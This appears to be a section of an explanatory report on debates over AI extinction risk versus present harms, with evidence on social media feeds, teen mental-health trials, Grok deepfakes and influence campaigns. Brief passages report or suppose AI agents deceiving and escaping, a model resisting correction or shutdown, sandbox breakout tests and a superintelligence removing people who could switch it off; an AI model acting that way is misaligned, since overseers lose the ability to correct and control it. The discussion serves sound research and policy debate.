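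Such a check will pass a harmful plan if the world model fails to foresee the injury or the developers have described "injury" badly. LeCun also predicts how developers will behave. "Machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them," he said in India, according to ThePrint, adding, "Of course, we won't do that." He wants many organisations to build open AI systems so that a handful of companies do not control the technology. This would spread power more widely, but more developers would have to get the guardrails right.

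### Suleyman on seeming conscious

In his essay *A warning about 'model welfare'* (September 2026), Suleyman describes AIs as "sequence completion engines, internally hollow". He denies that they feel anything or have innate preferences. He thinks consciousness probably arises only in living things, which have to keep their bodies stable to survive. On this view, experience evolved to help them do that, and a language model has no body to keep alive.

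Suleyman concedes that the science of consciousness is not settled. *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he would consider giving AI rights if he saw evidence of consciousness. Brown, unlike Suleyman, argued in his debate with LeCun that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of, and guessed that AI might be conscious by about 2036.

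For now, Suleyman worries about AI that merely seems conscious. In an August 2025 essay, excerpted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he feared that many people would believe the illusion strongly enough to campaign for AI rights and even AI citizenship. He wanted developers to make AI useful while "minimizing markers of consciousness", so that a chatbot would never claim to suffer or to want to live independently of people. A month later, in an article carried by the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), he predicted a new political division over AI rights and added that claims of AI suffering would be hard to rebut because scientists know so little about consciousness.

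His main target in 2026 has been Anthropic. In January the company published a constitution for its model Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have and which it uses in training. Anthropic says in the constitution that it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally, but that the question is serious enough to justify caution.

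Suleyman calls it circular to draw conclusions from Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its moral status. If Anthropic trains Claude on a text expressing that uncertainty, Claude's statements are a predictable result of the training and "not evidence of anything". This is a strong objection to relying on what Claude says about itself, but it does not show that Claude has no experiences, because a conscious system with the same training might say the same things.

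Suleyman also argues that a model trained to think it may be conscious and may have rights could be impossible to control. In December, he said Microsoft would not adopt similar measures, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026). Researchers could test his prediction by training otherwise identical models with and without passages about their possible consciousness and rights, then comparing how readily they accept correction or shutdown.

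This argument does not require the model to feel anything. A program that has learned to act like a wrongly imprisoned person might try to escape whether or not it minded being locked up. Suleyman believes AIs are not conscious, which is one of the most common reasons for dismissing the danger, but he still thinks they could become very dangerous. He wrote that the agents in the Hugging Face incident "were able to coordinate, deceive, escape, and self-sacrifice", and he called controlling something more capable than all of humanity an immense challenge.

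### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues, makes a related academic argument, that a language model strings probable words together without any reference to what they mean. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. At the time, Gebru helped lead Google's ethical AI team, so part of the argument came from inside the industry.

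In a May 2026 *Guardian* column, which Tafani (2026) reposted as *when you talk about these systems as conscious, you're actually doing marketing*, Gebru explained that "to parrot something is to repeat it without understanding." She accepted that language models were very sophisticated because developers had fed them enormous quantities of data, but denied that this sophistication amounted to consciousness or understanding.

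Bender, Gebru and their colleagues thought such programs could still do harm. A model trained on prejudiced text tends to reproduce the prejudice, and it lacks the understanding to recognise what is wrong. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft connected to the internet in 2016. Tay started posting racist abuse, though it did not become conscious or try to overthrow its makers.

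The paper also warned that readers would mistake fluent text for the work of a mind. People are used to hearing coherent language only from someone who means something by it, so they may trust a chatbot's answer as they would a knowledgeable person's. Training large models also harms the environment, whether or not they understand anything.

Gebru argues that chatbots are harmful partly because they have no mind, and that talk of machine minds makes the problem worse and helps companies sell chatbots. Suleyman, who runs AI at one of those companies, similarly advises the public not to see a mind in a chatbot.

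The parrot comparison best fits a program that learns only to continue existing text. LeCun, a critic of language models, explains that developers also train them on human ratings of their answers and, when the answer is a program or a mathematical proof, can automatically check whether it works. A model trained this way learns to produce answers that succeed, even if they are not the most likely continuation of anything a person wrote. That doesn't prove the model understands its answers, but "repeating" is no longer a good description of what it does.

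### The inference in steps

LeCun makes one argument about current AI systems and another about future ones. Both include premises about every possible AI system.

| Step | Claim | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | An AI system can threaten humanity by itself only if it can plan and act autonomously. | All possible |
| Premise 2 | Planning requires a model that predicts the consequences of actions. | All possible |
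| Premise 3 | Language models have no adequate model of this kind. | Today's |
| Premise 4 | Today's chatbots and agents rely on language models to choose what they do. | Today's |
| First conclusion | Today's chatbots and agents cannot threaten humanity by themselves. | Today's |
| Premise 5 | Intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. | All possible |
| Premise 6 | Developers can and will give more capable systems fixed objectives and reliable guardrails. | Future |
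| Second conclusion | More capable systems will not threaten humanity by themselves either. | Future |

A more popular version of the argument is based on consciousness instead of planning. Its proponents say that only a conscious being can want anything, that only something with wants can be a threat, and that chatbots are not conscious. Of these claims, only the last is limited to today's systems rather than all possible ones. LeCun's argument does not depend on this version, and Suleyman's warnings contradict it.

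The words "by itself" limit both of LeCun's conclusions. A person could still use a mindless program to do great damage by supplying the goal and much of the plan. LeCun and Zador listed weaponisation by malicious people among the AI risks worth worrying about.

The first conclusion will also stop being true at some point, and LeCun is trying to make that happen sooner. If AMI Labs succeeds in building systems that can predict the consequences of their actions and plan accordingly, the safety of those systems will depend on their objectives and guardrails.

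## The case for attending to extinction risk alongside present harms

A person can think LeCun is probably right and still want someone to study the danger he dismisses. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge and Bonn, based his reply to the *Nature* editorial on that point. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he set out the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

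### How unlikely is unlikely enough

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, had warned the day before that the cold made a launch too dangerous. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

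Price bases a stricter standard for dangers to the whole species on commercial aviation. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, and he assumes about three serious accidents a year, or one for every 10 million flights. He offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could threaten humanity.

This kind of reasoning relies on expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose faulty medical software is certain to kill 10,000 people over the next ten years. Extinction would kill about 8 billion, so the two expected losses are equal if the chance of extinction in the same decade is 10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or 1 in 800,000.

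| Chance of extinction within the decade | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 1 in 10 million (Price's aviation figure) | 800 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| 1 in 10 (Hubinger put it higher) | 800 million |

Richards and colleagues complained that a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would outrank a disaster certain to kill millions. Counting only people now alive, that chance amounts to about eight expected deaths, so their complaint applies only to someone who treats the harm as infinite or counts a vast number of future people. At Price's aviation figure, the medical software would still cause more than ten times as many expected deaths as the extinction risk. A risk can therefore be too high to accept without being the most urgent one.

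Disagreement among experts does not reduce the expected loss to zero. Someone who is 99% sure that the chance of extinction is zero, and gives the remaining 1% to an estimate of 1 in 10, should put the overall chance at 1 in 1,000, which still means 8 million expected deaths. Price accepts that major figures are on both sides, but he thinks those who want to set the concern aside carry a much heavier burden of proof. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas, that emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse.

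The comparison works well for research, which is cheap. It works less well for halting AI, because halting it over a false alarm could deprive patients of the kind of new medicines that Jecker and colleagues describe, and the lives those medicines could save should be counted too.

Expected loss also doesn't measure what a given sum of money would achieve. If a budget could prevent half the deaths from the faulty software, it would save 5,000 people. To match that, the same budget spent on reducing extinction risk would have to lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 1.6 million. Nobody knows how to measure so small a change, whereas hospitals can count deaths from faulty software. Someone who accepts Price's reasoning might still spend the next million dollars on fixing medical software.

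### When any catastrophe can claim priority

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about what goes wrong when tiny probabilities count. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can raise the promise until the expected gain favours paying. Similarly, someone who counts ten quadrillion future people can turn a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction into 10 million expected deaths. The same reasoning can support opposite policies, since one person may claim that building AI will doom humanity and another that delay will leave humanity defenceless against a future plague that only AI could have stopped.

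Price calls the objection reasonable, but replies that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". If the chance is 1 in 10, the case for concern doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

The dispute is then about whether figures like 1 in 10 are credible. Price points out that risk managers often have to work with rough probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and that the *Challenger* engineers also lacked large trials. But those engineers had data on the seals and had designed the part whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. Price concedes that the link between the AI experts and the technology they fear is much less direct.

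He also objected to the way *Nature*'s editors questioned the motives of the people giving warnings. He thinks institutions should filter out attacks on a messenger's character unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Such attacks sometimes do bear on credibility in the case of AI, because some of the people warning of extinction run companies that sell AI.

### Rules and tests that serve both concerns

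Price also asks, in reply to the editorial, why people should not care about both kinds of risk. He accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks this is a reason to take an integrated approach rather than rely on separate groups of specialists.

A law that gives outside evaluators access to a model before its release could help address both present harms and extinction risk. Evaluators could submit the same patient's history under different names to see whether the diagnosis changes with race or sex, and then test whether the model tries to break out of a sandbox. The two tests need different specialists but the same legal access. If companies also had to report both dangerous medical advice from chatbots and attacks that AI agents carried out without being asked, regulators could see which companies had repeated problems. A regulator with the power to limit deployment could keep an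 unproven scoring program out of hospitals, or hold back a model that had failed a security test.

Liability is less useful against extinction than against present harms. A company that must pay for each injury has a reason to look for faults before release, including faults that would matter more in a stronger system. But no court can award damages after extinction, and once the possible damages exceed a company's total worth, the threat of larger ones gives it little further reason to be careful. Lawsuits could reduce the danger of extinction mainly by making companies learn from smaller accidents.

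Research methods can also pass from one field to the other. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of interpretability, the effort to explain how a model reaches its outputs. Researchers first wanted interpretable models to address social harms such as bias, and safety researchers now trace the internal workings of models out of concern about existential risk.

Richards and colleagues claimed that work on known harms also helps against extinction, but that work on extinction can get in the way of dealing with known harms. Supporters of a slowdown could argue the reverse, since slower development would also give schools and workers time to adjust, whereas correcting a biased lending program would do nothing to contain a misaligned agent. The two aims still conflict in some cases. Publishing a model lets outsiders check it for bias but also lets anyone remove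 its safeguards, and a regulator with few inspectors has to choose which risks they work on.

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, has acted on both concerns. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, he described fighting the company's AI deal with the Pentagon. He sent a proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner wrote that Google then signed a contract without restrictions on killer robots or mass surveillance, and that he felt he could not stay "in good conscience".

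Turner also thinks AI may well kill everyone. At a summit in India in October, he put the chance at one in three within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). He said the figure was an intuitive judgement based on his experience in AI safety. A month earlier, in the *Guardian*, he had given roughly the same odds, with no time limit, for an AI takeover, which would not necessarily kill anyone. Since he gave such similar odds for two different outcomes, they seem to reflect a general level of alarm more than a calculation.

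He proposed slowing only the largest training runs at the leading companies, so that smaller firms could keep building tools such as an Indian start-up's farming assistant. Gebru's charge that extinction warnings market a company's products doesn't fit Turner well, because he had already resigned over something his employer was selling. We can't infer from one resignation how most people in AI safety behave, though. In his post announcing the essay, Turner complained that he had watched "powerful ethicists and institutions choose silence" about the military deal.

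### Present harms that add up to a catastrophe

Arguments about how to divide attention assume that present harms and existential risk are separate problems. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, questions that assumption. She cites a 2023 CNN interview in which Hinton distinguished his concerns from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

Kasirzadeh describes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the resources it needs for some goal and removing the people who might switch it off. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that gradually weaken the economy and political institutions. Eventually, an event that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

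To show how this could happen, she imagines the world of 2040. AI-made propaganda has left people with no shared way of checking facts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, governments watch their citizens closely, and criminals have taken over networks of household devices. None of this is fatal, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable. People who no longer trust official information riot, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

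If such a collapse is possible, Hinton's division does not hold, because surveillance and disinformation are part of the existential risk. The scenario also avoids several of the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues relied on. AI systems would not need to intend any harm, or to outlive humanity by running their own mines and power stations.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but most of those economies and supply chains recovered, so it doesn't give much reason to think the damage would be permanent.

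Critics might also say that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is a reason to build monitoring systems that look for early signs of instability, but she leaves open how to set the thresholds and how to tell when one is near. So she offers a plausible mechanism but no probability, and sceptics criticise arguments about superintelligence for the same reason.

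She wants governments to prepare for both routes. To guard against a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central controls on advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation and including international monitoring. She wants separate bodies to guard against an accumulative one by watching particular sectors and sharing what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

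Kasirzadeh notes that not every social harm has existential implications. A wrong diagnosis, for example, may injure a patient without contributing to the collapse of civilisation. Someone who cared about present harms only because they could lead to catastrophe would have no reason to care about that injury.

### Two kinds of threat to health

Doctors were among the first to put both concerns into a single set of demands. In May 2023, three weeks before the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, McCoy, Federspiel and colleagues published *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* in *BMJ Global Health*. They called for regulation of AI, a ban on some uses, and a moratorium on AI that could learn the full range of human tasks and improve itself (self-improving artificial general intelligence).

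The doctors included an example of harm that had already reached patients. The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023) reports that an AI-driven pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, gave readings that were too high for people with darker skin, so clinicians undertreated their lack of oxygen.

Most of the article looked beyond the clinic. BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* lists three sets of threats from the misuse of AI and the failure to regulate it:

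- the use of personal data to manipulate voters and watch citizens, with at least 75 countries besides China expanding AI surveillance;
- autonomous weapons, which could be cheap to mass-produce and able to kill "at an industrial scale";
- the loss of tens to hundreds of millions of jobs over a decade, which matters to doctors because unemployment is strongly associated with poor health.

McCoy and colleagues also considered machines far more intelligent than people, which might harm or subjugate humans "whether deliberately or not". They thought the possibility real enough to justify acting before anyone could be certain. Doctors know a good deal about how war and unemployment affect health, but they have no special knowledge of whether anyone can build such a machine. The bioethicists led by Jecker worried about many of the same present harms, but were more concerned about the treatments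 patients might lose if AI development stopped.

Some medical writers think their field neglects the threats from artificial general intelligence rather than present harms. Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, observes that bias, unsafe recommendations and privacy have received far more attention in medicine than those threats. Discussion of extinction may therefore crowd out other subjects in newspapers but not in medical journals.

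### Putting resilience first

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) proposed a way to prepare for very capable AI without assuming that it will end in superintelligence. It announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation, and sorted opinions about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as laws and the habits of organisations, that limit its effects.

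According to Kapoor and colleagues, many AI executives take only AI's power seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to keep people safe. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously and try to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. In medicine, for instance, they accept that slow clinical trials could limit the benefit of drugs discovered with AI, and want to ask how to speed them up.

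Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it as something like a separate species. The new essay still emphasizes slow institutions but predicts that capabilities will keep improving quickly. It also takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In STABL's first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers by leading AI agents, and the researchers see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

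Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they doubt that aligning each model, or keeping the strongest ones from people who would misuse them, will be enough. They want resilience to become central, meaning society's ability to absorb damage and recover when prevention fails. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers go down is resilient whether the cause was a careless update, a criminal or a swarm of AI agents. Kasirzadeh fears that present harms will erode this resilience.

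Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than safeguards can keep up, which is a reason for urgency. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected of the defences, but that may soon be out of date, because the charitable foundation linked to OpenAI has pledged $25 billion for work on "societal resilience", as Woollaston reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026).

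Resilience measures such as backup generators and paper records help people recover from an attack that ends. They would be little use against a superintelligence that could anticipate each repair and keep attacking, which is the case Hubinger and Turner fear most. Kapoor and colleagues expect human institutions to slow the effects of even very capable AI, and the priority they give to resilience depends on that expectation.

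## What is known about harm from AI in social media

Social media is one of the critics' two main examples of harm that AI is already doing, and the collapse Kasirzadeh imagines begins partly with online propaganda. The evidence is uneven. Researchers have run good experiments on how political feeds affect adults. The evidence on teenagers is mostly surveys and, since March 2026, court verdicts. Researchers have often counted the pictures and text that people make with AI, but have seldom measured their effects.

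### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a feed, the recommender system gathers a pool of candidate posts. A model trained on past behaviour then predicts, for each post, the chance that this particular person will like it, share it, reply to it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

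score = w<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>p<sub>n</sub>

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction and w<sub>1</sub> is the weight given to that reaction. Some weights are negative, so a post ranks lower if the user is likely to report it. In the code that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, a predicted reply weighed 27 times as much as a predicted like.

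In the following invented example, a company gives a like a weight of 1, a share 5 and a reply 10.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours of a free vaccination clinic | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Insult aimed at one party's voters | 4% | 1% | 6% | 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.69 |

The insult ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like or share it, because a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one. If the company cut the weight of a reply to 1, the clinic post would rank higher, with a score of 0.21 against 0.15 for the insult. A company that wants replies can end up ranking insults higher even if nobody there wants angry users.

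Real feeds show some of this pattern. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in a journal in 2025) reports an audit that compared the first ten tweets in users' ranked timelines with the first ten in chronological order. The ranking favoured emotional tweets that were hostile to the other political side. Users said those tweets made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked. Musk's account gained the most from the ranking, while Reuters, *The New York Times* and Forbes were among the accounts that lost the most.

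However, a later experiment on X found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts drew more than non-political posts (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*).

### What happens when researchers change the feed

The largest experiments took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta let academics alter the feeds of consenting users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a newest-first feed for three months. People spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, so the usual ranking had been limiting some bad material. However, Facebook users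 saw less uncivil content.

Their political attitudes did not detectably change, and neither did their dislike of the other party's supporters, known as affective polarisation. In a companion experiment, researchers cut the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, again without a measurable effect on attitudes. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the project showed the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation.

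In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues ran an experiment on X feeds without needing the platform's permission. They recruited American users who agreed to install a browser extension, which intercepted each person's feed and sent it to a language model for scoring. The model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to other participants' feeds, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

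The 1,256 people who finished the experiment rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but the researchers found no effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment. Both main results were only narrowly statistically significant, and the researchers did not measure whether the warmth lasted. The Decoder reported that the study later appeared in *Science*.

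Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking instead of one that researchers had designed. In 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions to the right:

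- they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime;
- they were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable;
- they were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.

The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Only about 1,200 of the participants had started on the chronological feed, and the change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

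Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts users followed while it was on. The algorithm showed them 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did and 27% more from political activists. Some users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see in a chronological feed. If this explanation is right, the Meta experiments may have found no effect because they removed the ranking after it had already changed which accounts people followed. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not observe.

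The experiments on X had different results for polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning the algorithm on or off had no effect on it, which matches the Meta result. Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect, but they used a browser extension that removed about 91% of the hostile posts people would have seen, a much bigger and more precise change than switching between two ordinary feeds. The results suggest that the content of a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents, but not that the current ranking has made Americans hate one another more than a chronological feed would have.

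The shift to the right is also hard to classify as a harm, since a conservative might welcome it. But people of any party could object that a company's choice of ranking moved users' opinions without the users asking for it.

### The dispute over teenagers' mental health

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes the best-known case that social media has damaged a generation. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he points out that depression and anxiety among teenagers began rising in several countries in the early 2010s, as smartphones and social media came to dominate their free time. Trends that rise together may have separate causes, so his critics want evidence that isolates the effect of the platforms.

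*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) found that access to Facebook worsened college students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which the three economists put at about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare students who had just gained access with students elsewhere who were still waiting. This is good evidence that Facebook caused the harm, but the students were mostly adults, and Facebook then had no recommender system choosing what they saw. The harm probably came from students comparing themselves with one another, which can happen without AI.

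By contrast, Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature*, noted that unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more, so even this figure may overstate the harm. The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in well-being, though its participants were adults with an average age of about 50.

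Social media could seriously harm some people even if its average effect is small. If it lowered the well-being of one teenager in twenty by a full standard deviation and did nothing to the rest, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations, which a survey could easily miss. Yet in a country with 20 million teenagers, a million would be badly affected. A trivial effect on everyone could produce the same average. Finding out which is true would require long experiments on teenagers, using data that the platforms hold.

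### What the American trials found

Juries have considered harm to individuals and companies' public statements. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or K.G.M., sued several platforms over the depression and body dysmorphia she developed as a child. TikTok and Snapchat settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026).

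Kaley's lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, an 11-year-old was four times as likely to return to Instagram as to a rival app, although the minimum age was 13. Kaley testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check her "likes". The companies replied that her medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

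The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) asked jurors whether YouTube had been negligent in its design or operation, and whether that negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." Ten of the twelve jurors agreed, one more than the law required, Manila Bulletin (2026) reported. The jurors did not have to decide whether the platforms had created her illness. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, repeating that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

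Whether social media harmed Kaley is a separate question from whether it harms users on average, so answering one does not settle the other. Her case also provides little evidence about AI in particular. Her lawyers challenged infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters, because federal law largely protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Some of these features do not require AI, and the verdict did not separate their effect from that of the recommender system.

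A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. Fortune (2026) reports that jurors found Meta had made false or misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. They also agreed that the company had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about effects on children's mental health. This case involved recommender systems more directly, because the state alleged that they steered children's accounts toward sexually explicit material and predatory adults, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

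The jury counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each. According to Quartz, the jurors found 37,500 breaches of each of two provisions, and one juror said 37,500 was the panel's estimate of how many teenagers might have been affected. The total is therefore not a count of documented injuries. A judge later ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and added $567 million for young people's mental health. He also ordered five years of supervised changes, including time limits for users under 18 and no overnight notifications.

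The largest case ended in a settlement before a verdict. On 18 August a trial against Meta began in Oakland over claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, the first of 29 states to have their consumer protection claims heard. The jury was only advisory, and the judge would have made the final ruling (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Eight days after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion (MLex, 2026) and to change the design of Instagram and Facebook, in a deal with more than 50 attorneys general. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives the amount as $18 billion. The settlement covers 48 states. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too soft.

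A payment on that scale shows how seriously Meta took the risk of losing, but a settlement does not establish what harmed anyone. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Meta and then Snap also settled during jury selection for the second Los Angeles test trial in the autumn. Thousands of lawsuits by families and school districts continue, so more evidence may come out in court.

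### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic picture, video or recording, made with AI, of something that never happened. When it shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without that person's consent, making and spreading it is itself a harm. The person can be humiliated or blackmailed even if nobody believes it is genuine. The number of such deepfakes is therefore much closer to a count of harms than the number of propaganda posts is.

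In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok replied publicly with the altered pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 Grok images that the chatbot had made about three million sexualised ones in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. No one can tell from a picture alone whether the adult in it had agreed. But the scale is not in serious doubt, and there would be many victims even if only a small fraction of the images were made without consent.

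X first limited Grok's image tools to paying users and then, in mid-January, said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. People could make sexual fakes long before Grok, first with image editors and later with specialised apps. With Grok, they could produce one by typing a short request and publish it where the victim's friends and colleagues would see it.

### Influence campaigns and political advertisements

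Political content made with AI is harder to judge, because its main harm depends on whether it changes what people believe or do. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts belonging to two foreign campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators set up a sham research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials publicly denied them.

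The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted hardly any attention.

An official denial is evidence that a claim reached people, but not that they believed it. The figure of 100 articles measures the campaign's output, and OpenAI did not show that they changed any reader's mind. OpenAI was also reporting on the misuse of its own product and could see only the part of each campaign that ran through ChatGPT. Even if no reader was persuaded, the forged documents and false journalists deceived editors and the centre's staff.

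American politicians used AI much more openly in the midterm elections a month later. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) cites a count by Poynter, a journalism institute, which found that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. Spending therefore grew from a very small base, about $60,000 at most. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party ran about 90% of the advertisements.

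The total includes very different uses of AI. Some campaigns used it in place of stock footage, which need not mislead anyone. Others made deepfakes of their opponents, including an invented monologue by a candidate for the Senate in Texas. Fortune reported in October that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% did not disclose it. Neither the spending nor the lack of disclosure shows how many people were fooled or voted differently. To find that out, researchers would have to compare voters who saw an advertisement with similar voters who did not.

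### Harm by design and harm by misuse

Some of the best-documented harms in social media came from a company's system doing what the company built it to do, and others came from someone using a tool to hurt or deceive people.

| Harm | State of the evidence | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people made without consent | Well established | Misuse, which Grok's design made easy |
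| Colder feelings toward the other party after a week of hostile posts | Shown in one experiment; small, and of unknown duration | Posts by users; a platform's ranking decides how many people see |
| More polarisation from ranked feeds than from chronological ones | Contested; no effect in the tests on Meta's platforms or X | Ranking working as designed |
| Lasting damage to some teenagers' mental health | A jury accepted it in one case; the average effect is contested | Mostly products working as designed |
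| Votes or beliefs changed by AI-made propaganda | Little direct evidence | Deliberate deception by campaigns and governments |

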